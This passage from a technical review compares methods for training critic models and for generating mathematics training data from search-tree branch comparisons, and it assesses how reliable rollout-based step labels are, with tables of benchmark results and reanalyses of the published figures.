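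These comparisons don't use equal amounts of computation either. Voting over eight solutions requires generating eight instead of two, but the critics in RefCritic write about 3,500 tokens per critique for the first actor and 8,000 for the second. *MMC*'s critiques are only a sentence or two long, so voting with a similar amount of computation would allow only a few solutions and might well lose.

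### The comparison with Critic-V

Liu and colleagues also compare their critic with the one in Critic-V, which was trained on errors that GPT-4o had planted. They report that Critic-V scores higher on MathVista, at 73.2%, and lower on the other three benchmarks. They say it does better on MathVista because its critic often reveals the answer, so the actor only has to copy it.

The table is less informative than it looks. Its final scores for Critic-V are identical to those Zhang and colleagues published, but its starting scores for the actor differ from the ones they measured. Critic-V does better when its final scores are compared with Zhang and colleagues' starting scores.

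| Benchmark | Critic-V as Zhang and colleagues report it | Critic-V in *MMC*'s table | *MMC*'s critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMStar | 60.7 → 56.2 | 60.7 → 56.2 | 60.7 → 60.9 |
| ScienceQA | 73.4 → 74.5 | 80.1 → 74.5 | 80.1 → 91.7 |
| MathVista | 61.4 → 73.2 | 58.2 → 73.2 | 58.2 → 68.1 |
| MathVerse | 25.8 → 32.9 | 31.9 → 32.9 | 31.9 → 39.0 |

Zhang and colleagues used only the ScienceQA questions with images, so the apparent loss of 5.6 points there probably comes from comparing two different tests. On MathVerse, both critics added 7.1 points. On MathVista, Critic-V's lead in points gained shrinks from 5.1 to 1.9. *MMC*'s critic keeps a clear advantage on MMStar, where Critic-V made the actor worse, and probably on ScienceQA.

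Zhang and colleagues ran two controls on MathVista that Liu and colleagues did not run in the same form. Their special prompt without any critique gave 61.8%, and critiques from the untrained model gave 63.4%. Training the critic therefore accounts for nearly ten points. That critic was trained on planted errors, so the case against planted errors looks weaker than the self-correction experiments suggested, at least for critics of visual mathematics.

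No one appears to have independently replicated *MMC*. Wei and colleagues describe the method in their August 2026 survey but don't retest it.

### Rewarding the critic for successful rewrites

*MMC* checks once whether a critique leads to a correct rewrite, then trains on the critiques that pass. Several groups use the same check as a reward. The critic writes a critique, the actor revises its solution, and training makes the critique more likely if the revision is right. The critic thus trains on its own critiques, without a reference path or an annotator.

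Xie, Chen and colleagues did this for code with a method called CTRL, in which a critique earns a reward of 1 if the revised program passes every test and 0 if it doesn't. They first trained the critic on critiques written by a model that could see the results of running the program. The critic itself could not see those results, much as *MMC*'s critic does not see the reference path.

On CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems, a 32-billion-parameter actor solved 7.88% of problems without a critic. Critiques from either the untrained model or the supervised critic raised this to 8.36%. With a critic trained by reinforcement learning, the actor solved 11.76% after one revision and 16.24% after five.

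The supervised critic failed because its critiques led the actor to spoil nearly as many solutions as it fixed. The actor fixed 3.52% of all solutions and spoiled 3.03%, which is over a third of those that had been correct. After the critic was trained with reinforcement learning, the actor fixed 4.73% and spoiled 0.85%. This critic also raised the score of GPT-4o, a stronger actor, from 20.61% to 23.03% in one revision. Gains on two other coding benchmarks were smaller, and on one of them the untrained critic helped GPT-4o more than the trained one did.

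*Critique-RL* directly compares both ways of using the check. One of its baselines repeatedly trains the critic on its own critiques, keeping only those that led to a correct rewrite, a filter similar to *MMC*'s. Two others, Retroformer and CTRL, use reinforcement learning with a reward for the actor's results. The table shows results for a 7-billion-parameter model on competition problems (MATH), school word problems (GSM8K) and multiple-choice algebra (AQuA). The last column shows how often the critic correctly judged whether a MATH solution was right.

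| Critic | MATH | GSM8K | AQuA | Judgement on MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.74 | 75.66 | 63.39 | – |
| Supervised training | 51.84 | 78.77 | 59.45 | 67.59 |
| Supervised training with repeated filtering | 54.06 | 80.52 | 57.87 | 69.71 |
| Retroformer | 52.34 | 80.82 | 63.39 | 68.03 |
| CTRL | 53.86 | 81.35 | 64.96 | 71.42 |
| Critique-RL | 58.40 | 87.72 | 65.75 | 85.20 |

On MATH and GSM8K, filtering does about as well as reinforcement learning that rewards only the rewrites. On AQuA, the actor does worse with filtering than with no critic. Critique-RL, which adds a reward for correctly judging the original solution, brings a clear improvement.

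Rewarding a critic only for the actor's rewrites fails in one of two ways, depending on the exact reward. If the reward is 1 whenever the final answer is right, the critic becomes cautious and recommends keeping the first answer, which is rewarded whenever that answer was already correct. If the reward is 1 for fixing a wrong answer and only 0.2 for keeping a right one, the critic becomes aggressive and the actor spoils more correct solutions. *Critique-RL* avoids both problems by training in two stages. The first rewards only correct judgements, and the second rewards successful rewrites, with a smaller reward for judgement. This matches *MMC*'s ablation, where the score head added more than twice as much as the filter.

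Tang, Xiang and colleagues also reward judgement and rewriting together:

R = R_judgement + λ × (share of 8 rewrites that are correct)

The second term counts only when the solution is wrong and the critic recognises this. Before reinforcement learning, the critic was trained on about 10,000 critiques filtered for correct judgements but not for successful rewrites. On AIME 2025 it judged 80.6% of solutions correctly, but its critiques raised the actor's accuracy only from 14.4% to 15.0%. Its suggestions were often vague or just restated the problem. Even the 80.6% may be unimpressive, because a critic that called every solution wrong would have scored 85.6% if 14.4% of the solutions were right.

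Reinforcement learning that rewarded the critic only for judging solutions brought accuracy after a rewrite to 18.5%. Further training with the same reward raised it to 19.6%, while further training that also rewarded successful rewrites raised it to 21.2%. The added reward therefore accounts for 1.6 points, and the differences on two other tests were similar. For the actor trained to reason at length, adding this reward raised one score by 1.2 points and slightly lowered the other two. This is modest evidence that a critic should learn directly from successful rewrites, and learning to judge solutions seems to matter more.

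RefCritic's results also suggest that a critic can learn from final answers much of what branch comparisons teach about locating errors. Training without any step labels raised its 14B model's F1 score from 49.7 to 68.0 on ProcessBench, a test of finding the first wrong step. SCRIT, the 72B critic trained on critiques written with a reference, scored 50.0 in the same comparison.

RefCritic requires more computation. *MMC* generates ten rewrites for each critique, only once. At every training step, RefCritic samples eight critiques for each of 128 solutions and eight rewrites for each critique. This adds up to as many as 2.5 million rewrites over the 300 steps that use the reward for rewrites.

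No study compares these critics with *MMC*'s on the same problems. The methods could be combined, since CTRL, Critique-RL and RefCritic all begin with supervised training on written critiques, and critiques from branches could be used for that stage. The supervised stage may not be necessary, though. *LLaVA-Critic-R1* (2025) trains a critic for questions with images by reinforcement learning from the start, rewarding it for picking the better of two answers rather than for successful rewrites.

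## What else can be made from comparing branches?

Comparing two branches can produce training data for a critic, but it can also help a model write better solutions for an actor to imitate, or instructions for an actor to read before it starts a problem. Three systems do this with search trees.

| System | Comparison | Writer | Product | Check before use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIGMA (June 2025) | Each step on the chosen path with up to two siblings | GPT-4o-mini | A rewritten solution | None described |
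| CRPS (April 2026) | A short correct path with a tempting wrong one | gpt-5-mini | A new solution | The final answer must be right |
| Branch2Skill (August 2026) | Each step on one path with its siblings | GPT-5.5 in most tests | Edits to written instructions | Validation scores must not fall |

The writer is the model that turns the comparison into text. In SIGMA and CRPS it is a general-purpose model from OpenAI, while a 7-billion-parameter model runs the search. A strong writer can produce good solutions without a search tree, so a gain over the raw search paths doesn't show that comparing branches helped.

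### Rewriting a solution step by step

SIGMA selects a path from the tree, and GPT-4o-mini revises it one step at a time. GPT-4o-mini reads each step and its siblings, writes a critique of their strengths and weaknesses, and uses the critique to rewrite the step while the other steps stay fixed. Other models train on the rewritten solutions, without the critiques.

Ren and colleagues compare critiquing and rewriting a solution to gradient descent, the standard way of training a neural network through many small corrections. The critique corresponds to the gradient, which gives the direction of a correction, and the rewrite corresponds to the correction. But the method computes no derivatives, so the analogy doesn't guarantee that a rewrite improves the solution.

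In the shirt problem, the chosen step might be "Now add the tax to the sale price", and its siblings might be "10% of 30 is 3" and "10% of 40 is 4". The critique could be that the chosen step lacks a calculation and that the tax base is $30. The rewritten step would then be "The tax is 10% of the sale price, so it is $3".

The published examples go well beyond such edits. In one, the problem is to find the area of a right triangle with angles of 30° and 60° whose altitude to the hypotenuse is 3. The area is 6√3, or about 10.4, but the chosen path ends in 4.5. None of the three candidates for its first step gives a correct length, and GPT-4o-mini rated as correct a sibling that puts the hypotenuse at 2√3, half its true length. The rewritten solution drops all these steps, calls the shortest side x and solves the problem from scratch, so the right answer must have come from the writer.

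The siblings were more useful in the algebra problem whose chosen path ends in 4,096. One step on that path has the wrong equations, and one of its siblings has the right ones. GPT-4o-mini could have taken the correction from that sibling, although its final solution again sets the problem up in its own way.

SIGMA's rewriting step doesn't require known answers, and Ren and colleagues don't describe any check on the finished solutions. At least one of these solutions has a wrong answer. The problem is to add each whole number from 2 to 59 to the product of all primes up to 61, then count how many of the sums are prime. The correct answer is zero, because each added number shares a prime factor with the product, so the sum is also divisible by that factor. SIGMA's solution gives 16 and cites a "known result".

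Unchecked data can cancel out the benefit of training. In *Socratic-Geo* (2026), a teacher model invents geometry problems for another model to train on. Removing the check on these problems enlarged the dataset from about 400 to 1,000, but accuracy on MathVerse fell to 39.09%, just below the 39.59% the model scored before training.

Ren and colleagues compare SIGMA with the raw search paths and with solutions that GPT-4o-mini wrote directly from the problems. Each dataset has 15,000 solutions, and the table gives average accuracy in percent on six mathematics benchmarks.

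| Training data | DeepSeekMath-7B | Llama 3 8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw search paths | 33.6 | 23.6 | 22.0 |
| Written directly by GPT-4o-mini | 45.5 | 33.5 | 29.0 |
| SIGMA | 46.9 | 36.1 | 31.6 |

On DeepSeekMath-7B, SIGMA beats the raw paths by 13.3 points, and direct writing beats them by 11.9, which is 89% of SIGMA's gain. The share is 79% for Llama 3 and 73% for Mistral. GPT-4o-mini can therefore produce most of the improvement without a tree.

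That leaves 1.4 to 2.6 points, which may come from the siblings or simply from more calls to GPT-4o-mini. SIGMA calls it twice for every step, while direct writing can take a single call per problem. A better control would have GPT-4o-mini rewrite the same paths without seeing any siblings. With Mistral, the advantage comes entirely from GSM8K and TheoremQA, a set of questions that require theorems, and the average over the other four benchmarks is slightly lower than with direct writing.

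### Writing a new solution around a mistake

CRPS includes a control of this kind. For each pair of paths, gpt-5-mini first names the step where they diverge, explains what each path does there and compares their overall strategies. It also notes a pattern to follow and a mistake to avoid. In a second call, it solves the problem again with these notes in its prompt, under instructions to present the warning as its own insight. For the shirt problem, the result might read:

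```
25% of 40 is 10, so the sale price is 30.
A common mistake is to take 10% of the original 40,
but the tax applies to the sale price.
10% of 30 is 3, so the total is 33.
```

In one example from Liu, Chen and colleagues, the problem is to count the ways to place 15 pegs of five colours on a triangular board with no colour repeated in any row or column. The wrong path multiplies factorials as if the board were a rectangle and gets 34,560. On the triangle, the rules force every peg's colour, so there is only one way. The new solution explains this and includes a warning against the multiplication.

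The two paths don't need to begin with identical text. gpt-5-mini aligns them by searching for the first step where the wrong path's logic departs from the correct path's. In the shirt problem, the tree puts the branch point too early for the tax-first mistake. Aligning by meaning could skip the harmless change of order and find the wrong subtraction after the $44, but only if gpt-5-mini can follow both methods.

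The 92% accuracy in finding the point of divergence, compared with 64% when each step is a single sentence, is weak evidence that it does. The test compares two ways of dividing text and doesn't involve shared prefixes, and Liu, Chen and colleagues don't report how many pairs they tested or who determined the right answer. Larger units also make guessing easier, because a random guess is right 20% of the time among five steps but only 7% of the time among fifteen sentences.

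The ablations are more informative. They use DeepSeekMath-7B with 30,000 training examples, and the scores are averages over the same six benchmarks.

| Training data | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Written directly, without search paths | 45.1 |
| Correct path rewritten without a contrast | 47.5 |
| Raw search paths | 47.7 |
| Random contrast | 48.3 |
| Comparison of whole paths only | 48.7 |
| Comparison of steps only | 49.0 |
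| Full CRPS | 50.4 |

Rewriting a correct path without a contrast does no better than leaving it unchanged. With gpt-5-mini as the writer in both cases, showing it a second path raises the result by 2.9 points. Removing the contrast also lowers the result for Llama 3 by 2.5 points and for Mistral by 2.2. This is fairly good evidence that the comparison itself helps, since the effect appears in all three models.

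Most of the gain comes from the choice of contrast. A random contrast adds 0.8 points to the version without contrast, and choosing paths that the search often visited adds another 2.1. The score also rises with the number of pairs per problem, from 48.1% with three to 50.4% with ten and 50.6% with fifteen.

Comparing only steps adds 1.5 points, comparing only whole paths adds 1.2, and doing both adds 2.9. Explaining only the point of divergence therefore gives about half the benefit. The other half depends on comparing the overall strategies, which an annotator given only the text after a branch point cannot fully do.

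It's still unclear whether the new solutions require warnings based on the actor's real mistakes or whether any warning would do. Liu, Chen and colleagues could test this by having gpt-5-mini invent a likely mistake without seeing a wrong path. If the invented warnings worked as well, much of the search would be unnecessary.

The order of the baselines is also surprising. Direct writing scores 11.9 points higher than the raw paths in SIGMA's test but 2.6 points lower in this one. One reason may be that CRPS scores its search paths against the known answers, so its raw paths should contain fewer wrong solutions. But the raw-path score is doubtful, because Liu, Chen and colleagues report the average on the four benchmarks outside the training problems as 38.4% in one table and 32.4% in another, for what appears to be the same model. With the lower figure, the overall average would be 43.9%,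 below direct writing. Rewriting without a contrast would then add 3.6 points, slightly more than the contrast adds.

### How much data CRPS saves

Liu, Chen and colleagues claim in their abstract that 60,000 CRPS examples match 590,000 conventional ones, and they call this a "20×" reduction, but the ratio is 9.8. The conventional examples come from DART-Math, a dataset of sampled solutions with right answers, built with extra attempts at hard problems. A reduction of about twenty times requires the 30,000-example CRPS dataset, which doesn't match DART-Math on every model.

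| Training data | DeepSeekMath-7B | Llama 3 8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| DART-Math, 590,000 examples | 49.4 | 39.7 | 38.8 |
| CRPS, 30,000 examples | 50.4 | 39.6 | 36.8 |
| CRPS, 60,000 examples | 52.0 | 41.9 | 39.1 |

The twentyfold saving holds for DeepSeekMath, is practically a tie for Llama 3 and fails for Mistral. The tenfold saving holds for all three.

Using a strong model to write solutions can also reduce the amount of training data needed, without comparing branches. In Ren and colleagues' tests, DeepSeekMath-7B scored 45.5% after training on 15,000 direct solutions from GPT-4o-mini and 41.5% after training on the 2.3 million examples in MMIQC.

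CRPS also beats SIGMA, by 50.4% to 48.2% with 30,000 examples each. Liu, Chen and colleagues state that they re-implemented SIGMA on their own search trees, but their SIGMA scores are identical to Ren and colleagues' published scores on all six benchmarks, so they probably copied them. If so, CRPS also had a newer model writing its examples (gpt-5-mini, versus GPT-4o-mini for SIGMA), which could explain the 2.2-point lead.

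### Editing written instructions

Branch2Skill doesn't change the actor's weights. It improves a "skill", a text of instructions that the actor reads with each new problem. One round of improvement works as follows:

1. The actor builds a tree for each of two training problems, with three alternatives per node, at most six steps and 40 search rounds. It rates each partial solution itself instead of using rollouts.
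2. After the search, the actor finishes branches that are still incomplete, so that they have outcomes to compare.
3. A program selects one path, a successful one if possible, along with the siblings of its steps.
4. The writer reads this material from both trees and adds, replaces or deletes instructions.
5. The actor solves a fixed set of validation problems with the old and new instructions, without any search. The new version stays only if no validation score falls.

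For the shirt problem, a useful edit would be "Calculate tax on the price after discounts". A correction such as "the tax is $3" wouldn't help with the next problem, which will have different numbers.

The last step is a broader test than *MMC*'s filter, which tests a critique only on the solution it describes. But some validation sets are very small. The one for ALFWorld, a benchmark of simulated household tasks, has 18 tasks, so each counts for 5.6 points. The rule also accepts ties, so it can keep edits that make no difference. SkillOpt, the main competing method, keeps an edit only if the average score rises, according to *Beyond Endpoint Performance* (2026).

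With GPT-5.5 as both actor and writer, Branch2Skill improves scores over no instructions by an average of 21.5 points across six benchmarks, compared with 19.6 for SkillOpt. More than half of this lead comes from LiveMath, a benchmark of research-level mathematics, where Branch2Skill scores 5.7 points higher than SkillOpt, a difference of seven of 124 problems.

The difference in token use is much larger. Branch2Skill used 141.3 million tokens to develop the six sets of instructions, 73% fewer than the 526.7 million SkillOpt used when *Branch2Skill*'s research team reran it. The comparison doesn't show how well SkillOpt would have done if it had stopped at 141 million tokens, so stopping SkillOpt earlier might achieve some of the same saving.

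Branch2Skill was best or tied for best in 26 of 30 combinations of actor and benchmark. The exceptions were on SearchQA, whose questions come with noisy search results, and OfficeQA, whose questions are about business documents.

| Actor | Benchmark | Branch2Skill (%) | Best result (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | SearchQA | 83.9 | 84.8, GEPA (another automatic method) |
| GPT-5.5 | OfficeQA | 70.9 | 72.1, SkillOpt |
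| GPT-5.4-mini | SearchQA | 79.5 | 80.2, SkillOpt |
| GPT-5.4-nano | OfficeQA | 29.7 | 46.5, human-written instructions |

Three of these gaps are small enough to be due to chance. The last is 16.8 points, and GEPA also did much better there, with 45.0%. GPT-5.4-nano is the weakest of the five actors on average, so it may have trouble following instructions that GPT-5.5 writes, but *Branch2Skill* doesn't investigate this.

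The software around the model can matter more than the method. *SkillOpt* (2026) reports 78.4% on LiveMath for GPT-5.5 running in Codex, a coding agent, compared with 60.5% for Branch2Skill in a simpler setup.

Instructions also carry over between models. GPT-5.5 improved from 37.6% to 56.5% on LiveMath with instructions developed from GPT-5.4's trees. That gain was 83% as large as the gain with instructions developed from its own trees. As with *MMC*'s critic, much of the benefit doesn't depend on the actor's own mistakes.

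### Contrast without a stronger writer

Branch2Skill's ablations separate the effect of comparing branches from the effect of the writing model's strength more cleanly than SIGMA's or CRPS's do, because GPT-5.5 both solves the problems and writes the instructions. The table shows percent accuracy for each type of material given to the writer.

| Material | SearchQA | LiveMath |
|---|---|---|
| The selected path alone | 81.0 | 46.8 |
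| The whole tree | 78.3 | 45.2 |
| The selected path with siblings | 83.9 | 60.5 |

Siblings add 2.9 points on SearchQA and 13.7 on LiveMath. Each gain is about twice the standard error from the limited number of test questions, so it is probably not due to chance, though it could be. Developing the instructions again might also change the results, but *Branch2Skill* reports only one score for each version, so the size of this variation is unknown.

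A further test suggests that the LiveMath gain is overstated. A search with only one alternative per node produces no siblings, yet its instructions scored 53.2% on LiveMath and 79.3% on SearchQA. Siblings add 7.3 and 4.6 points over those scores. This comparison is also imperfect, because a search with one alternative per node explores less.

The writer's strength still matters. When five models took turns as the writer for all five actors, the actors averaged 45.7% on LiveMath with GPT-5.5's instructions and 41.7% with the next best writer's. On SearchQA the gap was two points. *Socratic-Geo* attributes its gains mainly to the teacher's access to the code behind the problems and to records of the other model's failures, and less to the teacher's strength. Its task is different from comparing branches, but this explanation agrees with CRPS's finding that a strong writer benefits from seeing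 a real mistake.

*Beyond Rejection Sampling* (2026) uses TrajFusion, which joins wrong attempts, reflection prompts and correct solutions into single training examples, much as *Agent-R* does. TrajFusion consistently beat training on correct solutions alone, especially on hard problems. It reuses existing attempts instead of having a model rewrite them, so failed attempts seem useful even without a polished explanation.

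Contrast therefore appears to have its own effect. In CRPS it adds between two and three points with the writer held constant, and in Branch2Skill it may add more on difficult mathematics. Those gains are much smaller than the 7 to 12 points that direct writing by GPT-4o-mini added over SIGMA's raw paths. A project that reports only the total improvement over raw paths could easily credit the comparison with gains that came from the writer.

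The evidence that a shared prefix helps is weaker than the evidence that contrast helps. CRPS gets its gain from pairs that may have no steps in common. Branch2Skill gets better results from sibling branches, which share a prefix, than from the whole tree, which also contains unrelated branches. But the whole tree is much longer, so the amount of text may explain its worse result. Neither system compares the same writer's results from a sibling branch with its results from an independently sampled failed solution.

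## Does the branch point show where the error is?

When two solutions begin with the same steps but only one reaches the right answer, something after the branch point caused the difference. Comparing branches relies on the further inference that the failed solution's first step after the branch point is wrong. That is true in the shirt problem, where "10% of 40 is 4" is the mistake. In other problems that step may be sound, and the shared steps before it may already contain an error.

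### Four ways to blame the wrong step

Each row of the table pairs a reference path with a failed path. In all four rows, the failed path's first new step follows correctly from the steps before it.

| What happens | Shared steps | Reference path continues | Failed path continues |
|---|---|---|---|
| The slip comes later | The sale price is 30 | 10% of 30 is 3, so the total is 33 | Multiply 30 by 1.1. That is 31 |
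| The shared steps contain the error | 25% of 40 is 12, so the sale price is 28 | Check: 25% of 40 is 10, so it is 30. With tax, 33 | 10% of 28 is 2.80, so the total is 30.80 |
| The reference is right by luck | The sale price is 30. 10% of 40 is 4 | 30 + 4 is 33 | 30 + 4 is 34 |
| The answer key wrongly says 34 | The sale price is 30 | 10% of 40 is 4, so the total is 34 | 10% of 30 is 3, so the total is 33 |

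When the error comes after the branch point, a preference pair made at the branch point teaches the actor to avoid a sound step. A written critique can avoid this problem. The annotator in *MMC* reads everything after the branch point, so it can still find the 31, though that gets harder as the branch gets longer. CRPS's alignment by meaning could also skip the harmless first difference.

An error in the shared steps is worse for written critiques. The prompt in *MMC* presents the reference's ending as better, which steers the annotator towards the ending. The annotator may then object to "10% of 28 is 2.80", although the calculation is right. The later filter may not help, because an actor that corrected the discount once may well correct it again after a useless critique.

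In the lucky reference path, the actor taxes the wrong amount and then adds wrongly, and the two mistakes cancel out. The failed path differs only in the sum, which is correct. An annotator that follows the prompt would have to criticise the line "30 + 4 is 34".

A wrong answer key swaps the right and wrong solutions in every pair from that problem. A faulty answer checker does the same in some pairs, for example by rejecting "33 dollars" because the key is "$33.00".

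No one appears to have measured how often branch points coincide with real errors. There is evidence on how often solutions with right answers contain wrong steps, and much more on step labels from rollouts, which are also based on what happens after a step.

### Right answers with wrong steps

For *ProcessBench*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had experts with doctoral-level training in mathematics look for the first wrong step in solutions by twelve open models. Three experts read each solution, and up to two more joined if the first three disagreed. The project discarded about 30% of the solutions, mostly because no three experts agreed. The table covers the solutions that reached the right answer.

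| Problems | Solutions with the right answer | Share with a wrong step |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school word problems) | 200 | 3.5% |
| MATH (competition problems) | 500 | 18.8% |
| OlympiadBench | 500 | 32.2% |
| Omni-MATH (mostly olympiad problems) | 500 | 51.8% |

A right answer is therefore decent evidence that the reference path is sound on school problems, but poor evidence on olympiad problems. The experts also counted missing justifications as errors, so some of the solutions they faulted might still serve as references.

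Many of the first errors on GSM8K and MATH occurred within the first four steps. This complicates branch comparisons, because a longer shared prefix leaves the annotator less text to compare but makes it more likely that the error is in the part both solutions share.

Wrong answer keys seem to be rarer in mathematics. In under 1% of solutions, the experts found no error even though the answer differed from the reference, and most of these solutions were to olympiad problems. The true rate may be higher because the experts could see the reference solutions and may have deferred to them. Wrong keys can be much more common in other subjects, as Yeadon and colleagues found in physics. For document retrieval tasks, where a program can only partly check answers, Wei and colleagues describe the usual evaluation signals as fragile when noisy.

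### What a few rollouts can and cannot measure

Even when none of this goes wrong, node values are rough estimates. If completions from a node succeed with probability p and the search samples m of them independently, the standard error of the node's value is:

SE = sqrt(p(1 − p) / m)

If a node's true success rate is p = 0.5 and its value is estimated from m = 4 sampled continuations, the standard error is 0.25. The estimate will often be 0.25 or 0.75.

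The next table shows what this does to a comparison between two siblings with true values of 0.6 and 0.4.

| Rollouts per sibling | Standard error at p = 0.5 | Wrong order | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.25 | 17% | 23% |
| 8 | 0.18 | 14% | 14% |
| 16 | 0.125 | 9% | 7% |
| 64 | 0.06 | 1% | 0.5% |

With four rollouts per sibling, the search ranks the siblings correctly only about 59% of the time. Comparing one complete solution from each sibling is like using a single rollout. If exactly one of the two solutions is right, the wrong one comes from the better sibling 31% of the time. The search in *MMC* favours high-valued steps for its reference path, which should lower the 31% figure.

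More rollouts reduce this error but don't solve a deeper problem, which is that a node value measures the actor's chance of success, not whether the step is valid. Suppose the actor reaches the correct answer in 10% of completions from each of two steps. One step is wrong, but the actor sometimes corrects it. The other is valid, but the problem is so hard that the actor usually fails anyway. Both steps have a value of 0.1, so more rollouts would not show which one is wrong.

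Many datasets convert values into yes-or-no labels by counting a step as correct if at least one rollout succeeds. With eight rollouts, the valid step and the wrong step each have a 57% chance of being labeled "correct", and with 64 rollouts the chance rises to 99.9%. Adding rollouts therefore makes the valid step more likely to get the right label, but it also makes the wrong step more likely to be mislabeled.

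*Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models* argues on theoretical grounds that, among steps that count as correct, those with the fewest successful rollouts have the least reliable labels.

The effect this 2026 paper describes can be large. If all success rates are equally likely beforehand, a step with one success in eight rollouts has a 56% chance of a true success rate below 0.2, compared with 2% for a step with four successes.

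One experiment provides evidence against counting such doubtful steps as wrong. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, raised the share of successful rollouts that a step needed to count as correct from 1/8 to 7/8, and their models got steadily worse. Low-valued steps are probably a mixture of repaired mistakes and valid steps on hard problems, so relabelling them all as wrong fixes the labels on the mistakes but makes the labels on the valid steps false. Leaving these steps out of the data would avoid having to guess.

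### Rollout labels against human labels

*Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared rollout labels with human labels on steps from PRM800K. Across seven sampling models, the two agreed on 61% to 67% of steps. Larger samplers were no better. A 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model reached 65.5%, and a general model with 32 billion parameters reached 63.1%.

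A stronger solver fails less often after valid steps, but it also recovers more often from wrong ones. Ding, Shi and colleagues (2025) found both effects in *SCAN*, where they used four models to locate first errors in *ProcessBench* solutions, with eight rollouts per step. On problems that a model rarely solved, its rollouts failed even after valid steps, so the error label tended to come too early. On problems that it usually solved, the label tended to come too late because the model could still repair earlier mistakes. Most of these late labels were only a few steps off.

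Process reward models learn these faults from the labels. In one example from Xie, Xu and colleagues, a model trained on rollout labels gave 88.9 out of 100 to a step that treats 481 as prime, although 481 is 13 × 37. In another solution, the model gave only 40.3 to a step that correctly converts 212 in base 3 to 23 in base 10.

Zhang, Zheng and colleagues measured the effect on a larger scale. They trained the same 7-billion-parameter model separately on labels from eight rollouts per step, labels from a 72-billion-parameter judge model, and human labels. The table gives the resulting models' F1 scores on *ProcessBench*.

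| Source of labels | Training solutions | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts | 860,000 | 74.0 | 47.3 | 19.4 | 19.8 | 40.1 |
| Judge model | 860,000 | 60.9 | 49.5 | 39.4 | 36.1 | 46.5 |
| People | 264,000 | 68.2 | 62.6 | 50.7 | 44.3 | 56.5 |

The comparison between rollout labels and judge labels is the cleanest, because both cover the same solutions. The human labels cover different solutions, but they gave the best average with less than a third as many solutions.

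Rollout labels did best on school problems and worst on olympiad problems. On OlympiadBench, the model trained on rollout labels approved 41.3% of the sound solutions, while the model trained on the judge's labels approved 97.1%. This would be expected if rollouts from valid steps often fail on hard problems and the trained model learns to reject such steps.

The order reverses when the models pick the best of eight solutions by final answer. Models trained on rollout labels reached 65.9% accuracy, compared with 65.3% for the judge's labels and 64.9% for human labels, though a simple majority vote reached 66.2%. The differences are small, but they fit the view that a model trained on rollout labels learns to predict success more than to check steps.

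The weakness is clearest in solutions that reach the right answer through a wrong step. In 259 such solutions from Omni-MATH, a model trained on Math-Shepherd's rollout labels located 1.2% of the errors, compared with 28.2% for a model trained on human labels.

In *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026), a model trained on automatically inferred step labels still had a very low F1 on *ProcessBench*, while a model with large-scale step supervision had the best overall result.

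These results only partly apply to branch data. Preference pairs built from node values have the same faults, but a written critique depends on what the annotator finds in the text, so a good annotator can correct for a badly placed branch point.

### When the search has already picked a branch

Choosing branches by their estimated values adds its own bias. Suppose three siblings all have a true value of 0.5 and each gets four rollouts. The highest of the three estimates will average 0.71 and the lowest 0.29. Pairing the siblings with the highest and lowest estimates will therefore produce an average estimated gap of 0.41 between equally good steps.

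*SIPO* (Fu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a subtler version in the training of search agents, which answer questions by querying Wikipedia. The training program collects complete attempts, then picks steps to revisit, mainly by their surprisal, which is high when the model gave its own text a low probability. It returns to each chosen step's parent and samples a new sibling.

The two siblings share a prefix, but only the older one has passed through a filter. If surprising steps tend to lead to worse answers, the filter will tend to select worse steps, and the fresh sibling will look better by comparison. This bias doesn't come from noisy values, so more rollouts won't remove it.

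Early in training, selected steps scored 0.0756 lower on average than their fresh siblings (95% interval 0.0555 to 0.0961). The difference between two fresh siblings was 0.0008, with an interval that included zero. The scores are standardised rewards, and the two figures come from different training setups, so they show the direction of the bias better than its exact size.

Fu and colleagues respond with three changes. They standardise the surprisal scores before subtracting a penalty for steps that already have siblings, so that the penalty keeps the same relative weight throughout training. They draw two fresh siblings from each chosen parent, which gives a fair comparison between steps with the same history. Finally, they adjust the value V of a selected branch according to its rank:

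V_adjusted = V − w × a × h(r, n)

h(r, n) = Φ⁻¹((n − r + 0.625) / (n + 0.25))

Here r is the branch's rank among n candidates, and h approximates how many standard deviations above average the score at that rank should be. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. The slope a measures how outcomes change with the selection score. The weight w sets the strength of the correction and is 1 in the experiments. The program estimates a from all candidates in the previous batch, including those it didn't select.

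For the top-ranked of 20 candidates, h is about 1.87. If a is −0.05, the correction raises the branch's value by 0.09 to offset the expected effect of picking a surprising step.

On 1,536 recorded pairs, the formula predicted an average difference of −0.105, but the observed average was −0.078, so the formula overcorrects by about a third. Adding the rank correction to the other two changes raised accuracy on questions that require several searches from 44.78% to 46.58%. Used alone, the correction added only 0.38 points. These accuracy figures are weak evidence because each version was trained only once and its reported score comes from its best checkpoint.

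The same bias can enter critique data whenever a program selects a branch because it has some property and then samples an alternative to compare with it. Sampling two new continuations from the branch point would give a fairer comparison. If the program must keep the selected branch, it can at least re-estimate the branch's value with new rollouts that were not used in the selection. Neither fix shows whether a particular step is valid.

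### Remedies and their limits

The most direct remedy is to run more rollouts, but going from four to sixteen only halves the standard error. In the earlier ten-step example, that increase would raise the rollout text from 16,200 to 64,800 tokens per problem.

Extra rollouts are more useful along the failed branch. If most completions from "Multiply 30 by 1.1" succeed and most completions from "That is 31" fail, the error is in the second step. The binary search described earlier can find this drop in the success rate without testing every step. Finding the drop corrects a branch point that comes before the error, but the drop may come after the error if the actor can repair the mistake.

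Ding and colleagues allow for late labels by softening the labels near the apparent error. They label a step by dividing the share of its rollouts that succeed by the model's success rate on the whole problem, and cap the result at 1. If the model solves a problem half the time but only a quarter of the rollouts from a step succeed, that step gets a label of 0.5. They start using these labels two steps before the first step with no successful rollouts, and use only failed solutions to problems that the model solves fairly often.

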